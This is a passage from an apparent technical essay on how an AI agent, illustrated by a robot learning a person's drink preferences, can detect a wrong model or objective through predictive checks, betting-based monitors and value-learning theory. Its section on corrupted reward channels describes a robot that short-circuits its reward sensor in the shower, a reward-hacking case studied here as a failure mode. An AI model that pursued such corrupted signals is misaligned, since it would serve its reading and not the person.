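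A constructed example supports this advice. Kruschke generated 50 data points along a gentle curve and fitted a straight line. The test for curvature measured how far the two end points lay above the line and the two middle points below it. The fitted model would produce a value at least this large 11.6% of the time, which is not unusual enough to reject the line. But when Kruschke fitted a model that allowed a curve, the estimated curvature was 0.231, with a 95% interval from 0.201 to 0.258, clearly above zero. The first check missed the curve because of the measure it used. Kruschke warns that analysts could also try one measure after another until they got the result they wanted.

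In *The humble Bayesian*, Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013) agree with Gelman and Shalizi that a distribution over hypotheses cannot be the whole of statistical inference, and that a good Bayesian checks her models. But they would keep Bayesian confirmation, in which evidence raises or lowers the probability of hypotheses, as the central method. They also object to Gelman and Shalizi's treatment of the prior as a mere device for stabilising estimates, because an analyst who does not commit to the prior has less to learn when the data contradict the model.

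In *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’*, Gelman and Shalizi (2013) admit that they have no settled rule, in theory or in practice, for when a discrepancy is large enough to matter. They still distrust posterior probabilities of whole models, which they think depend too much on arbitrary details of the prior, and Kruschke shares that worry. But they concede that Kruschke may be right that a program could carry out the comparison in a Bayesian way.

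They reach this concession by imagining an artificial intelligence that does its own data analysis. They see no problem with inference, and can "just about" imagine it building larger models out of standard parts. But they cannot see how it would judge whether simulated data resemble the real data without a "homunculus", a little person inside to look at the graphs. Kruschke's larger model does not fully remove the difficulty, because Kruschke noticed the curve before adding a term for it. An agent working alone would need a stock of patterns to try, and could miss any others. Still, the logical argument at the start of this section shows only that the warning cannot be a rising probability for "all my hypotheses are false". The agent can run a check as a separate procedure and act on the result.

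### A prior over every computable hypothesis

Perhaps the agent could avoid the problem by including every hypothesis. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal prior, which covers every hypothesis that a computer program can express, including those that involve chance. A program of L bits has a weight of roughly 2^−L, so each extra bit halves it. A short program can express "coffee in the morning, tea in the evening", and a robot with this prior and a clock would soon favour that hypothesis.

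The guarantee behind this is simple. The agent's probability for any data is a weighted sum over all programs, so it can never be smaller than the true program's own term:

agent's probability of the data ≥ 2^−L × true program's probability of the data

Suppose the true program is 200 bits long. The probability the agent assigns to the data can then be smaller than the true program's by a factor of at most 2^200, however much data arrives. A forecaster that gave each observation half the probability the true program gives it would reach that limit after 200 observations. The agent must therefore predict almost as well as the true program from some point on.

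This guarantee covers only predictions of behaviour, and a robot needs more than that to serve someone. Many programs may predict a person's orders equally well while attributing different wishes to her, or none. Observing her may then never reveal her wishes, just as no number of tosses reveals the denomination of Belot's coin. The weights also depend on the programming language, so with limited data a different language can favour a different hypothesis.

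The biggest drawback of the universal prior is that no program can compute it. Computing it would require knowing which programs eventually produce an output and which run forever, and no general method can determine this. A real machine has to use a computable approximation, and for every computable forecaster there is a computable sequence that it predicts badly. A program can generate this sequence by running the forecaster and always producing the outcome to which it gives a lower probability. Sterkenburg and de Heide state more generally that no Bayesian agent can include every possible truth in its prior, even in theory.

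The universal prior also assumes that the agent is outside the world it predicts, receiving observations and sending back actions, but a real robot is part of its world. Suppose the person can read the robot's forecast for her next drink and always orders whichever drink it considers less likely. Her rule is simple, but if the forecast came from a true universal prior, no program could generate her orders, because it would first have to compute the forecast, which no program can do. Her behaviour would lie outside a class that was supposed to contain everything. Treating the robot's outputs as inputs to its hypotheses would help with people who respond to what the robot does, since "she orders the drink I did not prepare" is easy to express, but not with a world that depends on the robot's internal computations.

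A robot that uses a computable approximation avoids this paradox but lacks the computing power to run a complete hypothesis about its world. Such a hypothesis would have to reproduce the robot's own calculations, along with the person and everything else in the room, and the robot cannot compute all of that as fast as the events happen. It has to use simplified hypotheses, which may leave out the person's actual objective.

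## What checks can an agent run on its own model?

The simplest check the drink robot can run on its model is to count the coffees in its log. If "prefers coffee" is right, 100 orders should contain about 80 coffees, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4. The log contains 60, which is five standard deviations below the expected number. If the model were right, the probability of 60 or fewer coffees would be about 3.6 in a million. The robot can calculate this without considering a third objective.

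Bayarri, Berger and colleagues (2012) divide such a check into three parts in *Lecture 9*. A test statistic, T, is a number computed from the data, here the total number of coffees. A reference distribution gives the values T would take if the model were right. A measure of conflict compares the observed T with this distribution, usually through a p-value, the probability under that distribution of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. The reference distribution causes most of the difficulty, because a model usually leaves something undetermined. For instance, the robot's two objectives predict very different totals.

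### Predictions from the prior

In 1980 the statistician George Box proposed averaging over the prior. This gives the prior predictive distribution, m:

m(x) = the sum of P(x | θ) × P(θ) over all hypotheses θ

p = the probability that T(new data) ≥ T(actual data), with the new data drawn from m

With equal priors, the drink robot expects a total near 80 or 20, and hardly ever one in between, so a total of 60 should be strong evidence against the model. But the formula gives p ≈ 0.5, because it measures only the upper tail, and half of the predicted totals are near 80 and so lie above 60. Bayarri and colleagues point out that Box's approach suggests a more natural statistic, 1 ÷ m(x), which is large whenever the model gave the data a low probability. With this statistic, the p-value is about 3.6 in a million, which is the total probability of the logs at least as improbable as the robot's,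 those with 40 to 60 coffees.

This check tests the prior along with the rest of the model. If the robot had given "prefers tea" a prior of one in a million and then met a tea drinker, a total of 20 coffees would fail the check even though the right objective was on the robot's list.

### Predictions from the posterior

The posterior predictive check, which Donald Rubin described in 1984 and Gelman, Meng and Stern developed in 1996, updates the model first:

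p = the probability that T(new data) ≥ T(actual data), given the actual data

To estimate the p-value, a program repeatedly draws a hypothesis from the posterior and simulates a new log from that hypothesis. The estimate is the share of simulated logs whose T is at least as large as the real log's (or as small, if low values count against the model). The drink robot's posterior is almost entirely on "prefers coffee", so the result is again 3.6 in a million.

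The check works here because the robot's hypotheses cover only certain coffee rates. Suppose they instead covered every rate from 0% to 100%, all equally likely at the start. After the log, the posterior would centre on 60%, and the robot would predict about 60 coffees in another hundred orders, give or take 7. The actual total would then look ordinary, as would almost any other, because the posterior moves to match whatever total the robot observes.

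Bayarri and colleagues call this a double use of the data, once to fit the model and once to test it, and show that it can make the check too lenient. In one example, an analyst assumes that measurements scatter around zero with an unknown spread, and tests whether their average is too far from zero. With four measurements, the p-value never falls below about 0.12, however far the average is from zero, because moving the average away from zero also increases the estimated spread. In another example, they drew ten numbers from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and changed the largest to 8. The posterior predictive p-value for the largest number was 0.104.

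Their remedy removes the information in T before updating:

partial posterior of θ is proportional to P(θ) × P(data | θ) ÷ P(T | θ)

With this reference distribution, the p-value for the same outlier was 0.00006.

Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk (2005), in *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, found a case in which the posterior predictive p-value approaches one half as data accumulate, whatever the data are. They propose calibrating the p-value by simulating many data sets from the model, computing the p-value for each, and reporting how often it is as low as the one from the real data. One of their examples uses 66 measurements of the speed of light from 1882. A check for asymmetry had given a p-value of about 0.2, which Gelman and co-authors had attributed to chance. Hjort and colleagues reply that nobody can tell whether 0.2 is surprising without knowing which values the check usually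 produces.

In *Comment* (2007), Gelman disputes the goal behind these corrections. He argues that all models are wrong, so it matters little how often a check would reject a true one. In his view, the purpose of a check is to learn, preferably from graphs, how the data differ from the model's predictions. A p-value of 0.2 then needs no calibration, because it means 20% of new data sets would be at least as extreme if the model held.

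The epidemiologist Sander Greenland pressed the objection in an email exchange that Gelman published as *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*. Gelman wrote that "using the data twice" has no mathematical definition. Greenland answered that the data plainly appear twice in the formula. They also disagreed about an observation of 500 that the prior had made very improbable. Greenland would suspect a serious mistake, such as miscoded data, which the posterior check "pastes over". Gelman thought the updated model was fine for predicting future data. Greenland suggested that analysts always report a prior or calibrated check next to the posterior one.

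Gelman's position suits an analyst who studies the graphs and decides what to do next. An agent that must use a number to decide whether to raise an alarm needs to know how often the alarm would be false and how often it would miss a serious error. The leniency is therefore a worse fault for the agent.

### Data the model has not yet used

An agent can avoid using the same data twice by fitting its model to part of the data and testing it on the rest, as *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) proposes. *Holdout predictive checks for Bayesian model criticism* (2019) describes a similar method as a prior predictive check with a prior already updated on some of the data.

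Suppose each half of the drink robot's log contains 30 coffees and 20 teas. The first half makes "prefers coffee" about a million times more probable than "prefers tea". The robot then predicts 40 coffees in the second half, with a standard deviation of 2.8, and finds 30. The probability of a total that low is about 1 in 1,100, compared with 1 in 280,000 for the full log, so splitting the log leaves the robot with much weaker evidence against its model.

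Leave-one-out checks waste less, because they predict each observation from all the others. Tesso and Vehtari (2026), in *LOO-PIT predictive model checking*, study the position of each observation within its own forecast:

u = the probability that a new observation ≤ the actual one, given all the other observations

If the model is well calibrated, these values should be spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. But any two of the forecasts use nearly the same data, so the values are not independent, and standard tests of evenness reject less often than they should. Tesso and Vehtari's test instead computes a p-value at each point and combines the p-values with a rule that allows for dependence. A coloured plot then shows where the model fits poorly.

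### Betting against a forecast

A robot receives its orders one at a time, so it can also write down a forecast before each order and score the forecast afterwards. That way, no order influences its own forecast. Ordinary p-values don't suit continuous monitoring, because each new test adds another chance of a false alarm. Many recent methods use e-values instead. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains an e-value as the winnings of a bettor in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true.

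Suppose a bettor starts with one unit of wealth and stakes all of it on every order, believing that the true coffee rate is 60%. Each order multiplies the wealth by the bettor's probability for the drink divided by the probability under "prefers coffee":

coffee: 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75

tea: 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2

If "prefers coffee" is right, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain. On the actual log, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by 0.75^60 × 2^40 ≈ 35,000.

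Under a theorem called Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches c is at most 1 ÷ c if the hypothesis is true. A robot that sounds an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting a true hypothesis, however often it checks. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, simulated 10,000 sequences of up to 500 fair coin tosses and checked the wealth after each toss. The false alarm rate was 4.2%, but it rose to 22.5% when they chose the best-fitting rival in hindsight, which breaks the betting rules.

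The time to an alarm depends on how fast the logarithm of the wealth grows:

expected number of observations ≈ ln(20) ÷ average growth per observation

For the drink robot, the growth is 0.105 nats per order, the same KL divergence as in Berk's theorem, so the alarm should come after roughly 29 orders. Polson and colleagues simulated tosses of a coin with a 65% chance of heads and tested the hypothesis that it was fair. The formula predicted an average wait of 65.6 tosses, and the simulated average was 68.2. Individual waits varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 53.

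To test its whole list, the robot can run a separate bet against each objective and raise an alarm once every bet has reached 20 at some point. If one of the objectives is true, the bet against it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, so the chance of a false alarm for the whole list is also at most 5%. The bet against "prefers tea" needs only about 8 orders to reach 20, so the robot mostly waits for the other bet.

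The test can miss a wrong forecast if the bettor's own belief is further from the truth. Polson and colleagues generated data with a true rate of 55% and bet against a forecast of 50% by backing a rate of 80%. Because 80% is further from the true rate than 50% is, the bettor's wealth failed to reach the threshold in any of 500 runs of 300 observations. A mixture of bets reduces this risk but delays the alarm. If the drink robot spread its first unit evenly over all possible coffee rates, it would end with about 4,300 units instead of 35,000, and the alarm would come after about 45 orders instead of 29.

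*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) develops e-values that test whether probability forecasts are calibrated, and applies them to weather forecasts. An agent could run the same kind of test on its own forecasts, even though its own probabilities rule out failing it.

### The choice of what to measure

The log of 80 morning coffees and 20 evening teas, which the catch-all hypothesis failed to flag, is a harder case because its totals are exactly what "prefers coffee" predicts. The table shows the results of several checks of "prefers coffee" on this log and the original one. In the last row, the bettor assigns 95% probability to coffee each morning and to tea each evening.

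| Check | 60 morning coffees, 40 evening teas | 80 morning coffees, 20 evening teas |
|---|---|---|
| p-value for a total this low | 0.0000036 | 0.54 |
| p-value for so few evening coffees | about 10^-28 | about 10^-14 |
| Wealth from betting on a 60% coffee rate | 35,000 | 0.0001 |
| Wealth from betting on all coffee rates | 4,300 | 0.1 |
| Wealth from betting on the hour | about 10^31 | about 10^19 |

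Only the checks that use the hour detect the error in the second log. More orders with the same mix would not help the other checks detect it, because the total matches the forecast. *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (2026) likewise ties the power of a posterior predictive check to the set of test functions it uses. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) warns that passing such a check does not validate a model. It adds that a check can fail either because the model cannot produce the data or because the program computed the posterior inaccurately. A robot that relies on approximations would have to consider both possibilities.

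Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, measured how much the choice matters for an agent that acts. Their monitors bet against a whole set of models, using only bets that are fair under every model in the set. In one example, an agent moves left or right along a line of 13 cells. In its models, a move succeeds 65% to 85% of the time. The true rates are 95% for moves to the right and 55% for moves to the left, because a wind blows to the right. The agent tries to go left nine times out of ten.

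A monitor that was given the wind in advance took about 130 steps to raise the alarm. One that learned a separate error rate for every cell and action took about 2,100, because it had to relearn the wind's effect in each cell. One that used only the probability the models had assigned to each outcome took about 1,200. Adding the agent's coordinates, which let the monitor learn that the agent was landing further right than expected, reduced this to about 350.

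When the agent went left and right equally often, the errors cancelled. Moves succeeded 75% of the time on average, in the middle of the predicted range, and the monitor that used only predicted probabilities could not detect the wind at all.

Kurečka and colleagues ran 925 test cases in 23 environments. They compared the monitors on runs in which an ideal monitor that knew the true probabilities had raised an alarm. Their general-purpose design missed 5.0% of these runs, while two earlier designs missed 15.8% and 21.5%. In the grid worlds, adding coordinates nearly doubled the number of runs in which it detected the error.

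Their guarantee allows the truth to vary within the set from step to step. For the drink robot, this would permit any coffee rate between 20% and 80%, so no bet on a constant rate would profit on average from a person who orders coffee 60% of the time. A bet on the hour would still work. It could multiply the wealth by about 1.19 whenever she followed her habit and by 0.25 whenever she didn't, and the wealth would reach 20 at the eighteenth order.

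### Small errors and large samples

A sensitive check has the opposite problem, because it can flag an error that doesn't change what the robot should do. Suppose the "prefers coffee" model predicts that a person will order coffee about 80% of the time, and the actual rate is 78%. The robot would still be right to bring coffee. Even the best bet on a constant rate gains only 0.0012 nats per order against the model, so it needs about 2,500 orders to reach 20 times its starting value. But after 100,000 orders, the number of coffees would be about 16 standard deviations below the model's prediction.

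Almost every model is slightly wrong, so almost every model will fail some check given enough data. Bruce Lindsay and Jiawei Liu proposed grading models by an index that is roughly the number of observations needed to detect that a model is false. *Misspecification in Statistical Models* (2026) recommends this index as a very natural quantity. By that standard, "prefers coffee" is a far better model of someone who orders coffee 78% of the time than of someone who orders it 60% of the time.

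Gelman's *Comment* gives a real case in which 12.6% of the seats in a set of elections changed party, while the model's 95% interval was 13.0% to 14.3%. The model clearly failed to fit this aspect of the data, but an error of about one percentage point had no practical significance.

The designer can build such a tolerance into the test. If an error of five percentage points is acceptable, the robot bets against every coffee rate from 75% to 85% at once, with multipliers of 0.8 for coffee and 1.6 for tea. A person who orders coffee 78% of the time then has at most a 5% chance of ever causing an alarm. A person who orders it 60% of the time still causes one, but after about 55 orders instead of 29.

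Choosing the tolerance is harder than applying it, because a small overall misfit may matter a great deal to the person. If the missing two percentage points are the days when she takes a medicine that reacts badly with coffee, a robot with this tolerance would probably never raise an alarm about them. A tolerance for prediction errors is therefore a poor substitute for judging which errors would do harm.

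### Checks without a statistician

A program can carry out all the arithmetic above, and Kurečka and colleagues' monitors need at most a few milliseconds per step. Several recent tests also remove some of the choices a statistician would otherwise make.

A program can check a Bayesian model by testing whether a draw from its posterior could plausibly have come from its prior. This works because, if a parameter comes from the prior and the data from the likelihood, a single draw from the posterior has exactly the same distribution as a draw from the prior. Covington and Miller (2025), in *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks*, use this fact and rewrite every random part of the model as a number that should be evenly distributed between 0 and 1. Standard tests can then search any group of data points or parameters for departures from that even distribution.

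*Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) compares the ordinary Bayesian predictions with those of a second distribution over the same hypotheses, chosen to predict well. A gap between the two indicates misspecification. The method assumes independent data, but an agent that finds a gap can immediately switch to the second set of predictions. For the drink robot, these might resemble the predictions of the two-to-one blend of its objectives, which still does not account for the hour.

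*Anytime-valid goodness-of-fit test by e-spacings* (Hao and Chan, 2026) tests a hypothesis about continuous measurements, such as the force of a push, by betting on the gaps between observations. It rescales the data so that they would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the hypothesis were correct. The next observation should then fall into the widest gap with a probability equal to the gap's width. If observations fall into the widest gaps less often than that, the hypothesis puts too much probability there. The test is especially good at finding such local errors and needs no rival hypothesis, but the hypothesis it tests must specify the whole distribution.

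Other monitors look for change over time. *WATCH* (2025) monitors deployed AI systems by building on a betting method that tests whether the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. That method could detect that a person had switched from coffee to tea in March, but it could not detect an error that the model had made in the same way since the first day.

An agent can also run many checks at once if it corrects for how many it runs. *Tests for model misspecification in simulation-based inference* (2024) combines 300 tests for local distortions and 3 overall tests into a single p-value that corrects for all 303. Without this correction, 303 tests of a correct model at the 5% level would produce about 15 false alarms on average.

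Language models can now help decide what the tests should measure. In *CriticAL* (2024), a language model receives a description of the data and the model being tested, and writes test statistics as short programs. The system computes a posterior predictive p-value for each one, and the language model explains the discrepancies in words. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) uses this method in an automated search for models of human behaviour. A critic agent looks for significant failures of the current best model, so that the next round of candidates can correct them.

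This partly replaces the "homunculus" that Gelman and Shalizi thought a machine would need. Given the drink robot's log, such a critic could well propose comparing mornings with evenings, because the idea is familiar and the log records the hour. But its test statistics can use only the columns in the data, so it could not test that idea if the robot had never recorded the hour.

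## Can an agent tell a wrong objective from a wrong model of the person?

The drink robot observes only the person's orders, not how much she likes a drink, so every check so far has tested an objective and the human model together. The p-value of 3.6 in a million could arise because "prefers coffee" is wrong, because β is wrong, or because the person does not choose between the drinks the way the formula assumes.

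A robot that learns only from behaviour cannot test its model of the person against a known case, because it never already knows what the person wants. Many other instruments also depend on a model, but people can usually test it this way. For example, a thermometer relies on a model of how mercury expands, which a technician can test in melting ice because she already knows the ice's temperature.

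### Blaming the noise

Suppose the designer lets the robot estimate β instead of fixing it. If the preferred drink is worth one unit more than the other, "prefers coffee" gives coffee odds of exp(β) to 1. The log contains 60 coffees and 40 teas, so the best estimate is

β = ln(60 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.405

This is about 29% of the earlier value, ln(80 ÷ 20) ≈ 1.386. The robot now expects 60 coffees in 100 orders, and the check on the total passes.

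The new estimate also removes most of the robot's confidence. "Prefers tea" fits the log best when β = 0, meaning she orders at random. The log is then only about 7.5 times more probable under "prefers coffee" than under "prefers tea". The earlier odds of a trillion to one depended on assuming that she orders her preferred drink 80% of the time.

The robot's model still fails a check by time of day. If she orders coffee 60% of the time regardless of the hour, the probability of 60 coffees in 60 mornings is 0.6^60, or about 5 × 10^-14. But the robot can run this check only if it records the hour and is programmed to compare mornings with evenings. Otherwise it will conclude that she is indecisive, although she always orders exactly what she wants.

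Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a person who maximises expected reward will nearly always have a single best action, so her choices should not look random. Economists who infer preferences from choices account for the apparent randomness in real data by assuming that the person sees things the analyst does not. A robot without a clock, for example, would be missing the time of day. A low β can therefore mean either that the person makes mistakes or that the robot's records are incomplete, which complicates its use as an alarm in the robot experiments of Bobu and colleagues.

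The robot also can't separate β from the strength of a preference, because only the product β × R enters the formula. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that assuming the wrong noise level amounts to learning a rescaled reward. It bounds how suboptimal the person looks by the learner's standard, and the bound grows with the square of the relative error in β. An error of 10% contributes a factor of 0.01, while the drink robot's overestimate contributes about 0.5. Rescaling doesn't change which drink ranks higher, so it is harmless if the robot only has to pick the better one, but it matters if the robot must weigh her wish for coffee against another person's wish for quiet.

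### Two explanations for the evening tea

Suppose the robot does record the hour, and the check by time of day fails. One repair is to change the objective to "coffee in the morning, tea in the evening". Another is to keep "prefers coffee" and change the human model. Perhaps she believes the coffee machine shuts down at six, so she orders tea. Both repairs predict every order in the log, so no check on the log can separate them. But they call for different actions, because if she is mistaken about the machine, the robot should offer her coffee tonight.

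The robot could tell her that the machine is on. If she then starts ordering coffee in the evening, the robot's objective was right and its model of her was wrong. If she keeps ordering tea, her tastes may change with the hour, or she may not have believed the robot. Experiments like this can rule out particular explanations because they predict different behavior in a new situation.

The same issue arises in economic policy. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark's very high tax on new cars, which had varied so little that researchers could not tell directly from past data how a cut would affect buyers. They instead inferred consumers' preferences from behaviour under the old tax and simulated other rates. Such a forecast can be wrong even if the model fits all the existing data, because the model may not correctly separate what buyers want from how they choose.

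### Any objective fits any behaviour

In general, no experiment on behaviour can settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this for an observer who already knows a person's policy perfectly. A policy specifies what she does in every situation. A planner, p, is a rule that turns a reward function R into a policy, and it contains all her rationality and all her biases. The observer has to find a pair (p, R) that produces her policy π:

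p(R) = π

For every reward function and every policy π, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return π.

The drink robot's person orders coffee in the morning and tea in the evening. She may want those drinks at those hours, but three odd pairs fit her behaviour equally well:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces these orders whatever the reward.
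- Her reward is 1 for doing exactly what she does and 0 for anything else, and she maximises it perfectly.
- Her reward is −1 for doing exactly what she does and 0 for anything else, and she minimises it perfectly.

*Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* describes people under these explanations as "fully rational", "fully anti-rational" or without any preferences. Every sensible pair of reward and planner also has a mirror image, which reverses the sign of the reward and uses a planner that reverses it back. A robot that adopted the mirror image would predict her orders perfectly but bring her the drink she wanted less.

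Preferring the simplest pair does not reliably identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. A short program can recover the policy from any pair by applying p to R, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three odd pairs needs only the policy and a few fixed instructions, so it is close to the minimum length. The mirror image's program is only a few instructions longer or shorter than the original's.

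Armstrong and Mindermann then conjecture, with informal arguments, that the sensible pair is probably far more complex than the minimum, because it has to specify how biased a person is in every situation. For example, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a sensible pair would have to specify by how much. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as a bias, so the pair would contain choices that the person's behaviour does not determine.

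### Objections to the simplicity argument

The conjecture is the weakest step. A sensible pair may be very complex, but so is human behaviour. If brains produce behaviour by forming something like a reward and then planning, the shortest program for the behaviour may do the same. The odd pairs would then have to contain that program plus a few instructions, so the sensible pair would be slightly simpler. This could be true even if human biases are complicated. But a brain probably doesn't contain a single reward function that a short program could extract.

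Even if the objection succeeds, simplicity does little to rule out the mirror image. If reversing the signs takes ten extra bits, the original pair is about a thousand times more probable than its mirror image under a universal prior, and no observation will change those odds. A different programming language could shrink or reverse this advantage.

Another objection is that the argument would also refute physics. Physicists divide events into laws and initial conditions, but "there are no laws, only a complete list of events" fits the data too. A physicist who wants only predictions can safely use an odd division if it predicts the same result as the usual one for every possible experiment. The robot needs more than predictions, because it has to decide which part of the pair to serve and which to correct for.

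People also infer one another's wishes every day, and their inferences often agree well. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share assumptions about wishes and rationality that they did not get from observation. They call these normative assumptions and want designers to find a minimal set. One simple example is the requirement that β is never negative, which excludes people who reliably choose what they want less.

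More kinds of evidence help only with further assumptions. The person could tell the robot that she wants tea in the evening, but speech is behaviour too, and the robot must assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants. Brain scans would provide evidence that the theorem doesn't cover, because they could distinguish two brains that produce the same behaviour in different ways, but somebody would still have to decide which process in the brain counts as a wish.

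### How accurate must the human model be?

A designer who accepts some normative assumptions might hope that a nearly correct human model will lead to a nearly correct objective. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, show that there is often no such guarantee. Let f be the human model that the robot assumes and g the one that actually produces the person's behaviour. If her true reward function is R*, the robot observes the policy g(R*) and settles on a reward function R' for which

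f(R') = g(R*)

The robot then reproduces her policy exactly, so a check that compares her behaviour with its predictions will find nothing wrong.

Skalse and Abate call f "ε-robust to misspecification with g" if four conditions hold:

- Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
- Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
- Every policy that g can produce is one that f can also produce, so the robot never sees behaviour that its model calls impossible.
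- The two models differ.

Their main measure of distance between two reward functions runs from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when one ranks them in the reverse order of the other.

The broadest negative result applies to continuous models of human behaviour, which include the usual noisy ones. However closely the person's actual behaviour follows the assumed model, the distance between her inferred and true preferences can't be guaranteed to fall below any value less than 1. In the drink robot example, suppose the person slightly prefers coffee and the assumed model predicts that she will order it 50.1% of the time. If a small bias leads her to order it 49.9% of the time, the robot will infer the opposite preference. The mistake matters little if she hardly cares which drink she gets, but a nearly even split could also come from someone who cares a great deal and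 chooses badly.

Two further theorems concern the parameters of the human model. They build on an ambiguity that exists even if the model is correct. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour fixes a reward function only up to a "potential", an arbitrary number Φ for each state of the world. In Skalse and Abate's notation, s is the current state, s′ is the next one, and the alternative reward is

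R + γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, the value now of one unit of reward at the next step. The added terms give the person γ × Φ(s′) when she reaches state s′ and subtract Φ(s′) one step later, which equals the earlier gain once discounted by γ. They change none of her decisions, so an observer can't detect them. They are also harmless, because they don't change the ranking of policies.

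The loan cancels only if the robot has the right discount factor. If it assumes 0.99 and the true value is 0.98, a loan of 1,000 leaves an unearned reward of 10 each time the person reaches that state. Because loans can be of any size, even a tiny error in the discount factor can make the inferred objective badly wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that, without limits on the possible reward functions, the usual human models are not ε-robust to any such error for any ε below 0.5, a distance they consider very large. They prove the same for errors about how actions change the world. But an error in β does no damage by their measure, because it only rescales the reward.

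These theorems describe the worst case, and typical errors may be much smaller. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid some of the negative results, as long as the true one remains in the set. A robot that must detect a missing objective cannot assume that it does. Some experimental evidence is also encouraging. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Chan and colleagues found large errors in inferred rewards when the human model was wrong, but smaller errors as the model became more accurate.

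The same survey cites evidence that real human behaviour differs observably from data simulated from the standard models. A sensitive check on those models should therefore fail for almost any person, whether or not the robot has the right objective. The more certain the designer is that the human model is wrong, the weaker a failed check is as evidence about the objective.

### Corrupted reward signals

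The person could give the robot a score for each drink instead, but the robot would then depend on the accuracy of the scores. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, study an agent that receives a reward signal in each state of its world. A corruption function, which may differ from state to state, turns the true reward into the observed one:

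observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s)

In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reading. The robot might conclude that the shower is wonderful or that the sensor is faulty. If every corruption function is possible, it has no way to tell which is true.

The proof uses a mirror image, as Armstrong and Mindermann's does. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every world has a counterpart in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function reverses the change before producing the signal. The agent observes the same thing in both worlds, but its true rewards in them add up to 1 at every step, so a policy that does well in one does badly in the other. Everitt and colleagues conclude that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest worst-case regret any policy could have.

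Limiting the number of corrupt states does not solve the problem. In one set of constructed worlds, at most two states are corrupt, most states have a fairly high reward, and the agent can move freely and stay anywhere. If 100 states might be corrupt, a Bayesian agent can still lose 0.99 units of reward per step in the worst case, even if it treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward. The agent explores and settles on the state its evidence favours, which may be a corrupt one. Revisiting that state doesn't expose the error, because the agent gets the same reading each time.

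Richer feedback can help if it lets the agent learn about one state while in another, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. Suppose at most q states corrupt the reports that an agent receives there. The agent can learn every true reward in finite time if it can reach every state and, for each state, gets reports about it from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, at most q reports are wrong, so the majority is right.

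For example, if the drink robot's microphone garbles speech in at most two rooms, it can ask about evening drinks in five rooms and trust the majority. But if the person prefers tea and says "coffee" in all five rooms to be polite, because she thinks tea is expensive, the majority is wrong. The theorem assumes that errors depend on where the robot is, which fits a faulty sensor much better than a person's biases. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that without some limit on corruption, an agent cannot distinguish reports that are all correct from reports that are all wrong in a consistent way.

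According to *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, stories about human values and careful evaluations in a controlled setting could realistically meet its conditions. Assistance games are less likely to, because a person's action mainly gives information about states she can soon reach. In the paper's two-state example, the robot always sees the person in one state act as if she wants to stay. Either she does want to stay and sometimes fails, or she is trying to leave and the robot misperceives her actions. Both explanations predict the same observations. If she is trying to leave but the robot considers misperception less likely, it will keep her there indefinitely.

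### Narrow and broad human models

How much the designer lets the human model vary affects both what a check can detect and what the robot will believe. The table shows the results of applying four versions of the model to the original log of 60 morning coffees and 40 evening teas. The middle columns show tests of "prefers coffee" with the best-fitting β, and the last column compares the two objectives, each at its own best fit.

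| What the robot can adjust | p-value for a total this low | Probability of no coffee in 40 evenings | Odds for "prefers coffee" against "prefers tea" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (β is 1.386) | 0.0000036 | about 10^-28 | a trillion to 1 |
| One β, not negative | 0.54 | about 10^-16 | 7.5 to 1 |
| Separate βs for morning and evening, not negative | about 10^-12 | about 10^-12 | a million to 1 |
| Separate βs for morning and evening, of either sign | 1 | 1 | even |

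With a fixed β, both checks fail, so the robot can tell that something is wrong. With a single adjustable β, the check on the total passes and only the check by time of day fails. The last version passes both because it can represent a coffee lover who reliably orders the wrong drink every evening. It can equally represent a tea lover who does so every morning, so the log is no longer evidence for one objective over the other. The misfit is detectable in the third version because negative values are banned, and the robot could not have learned that ban from her orders.

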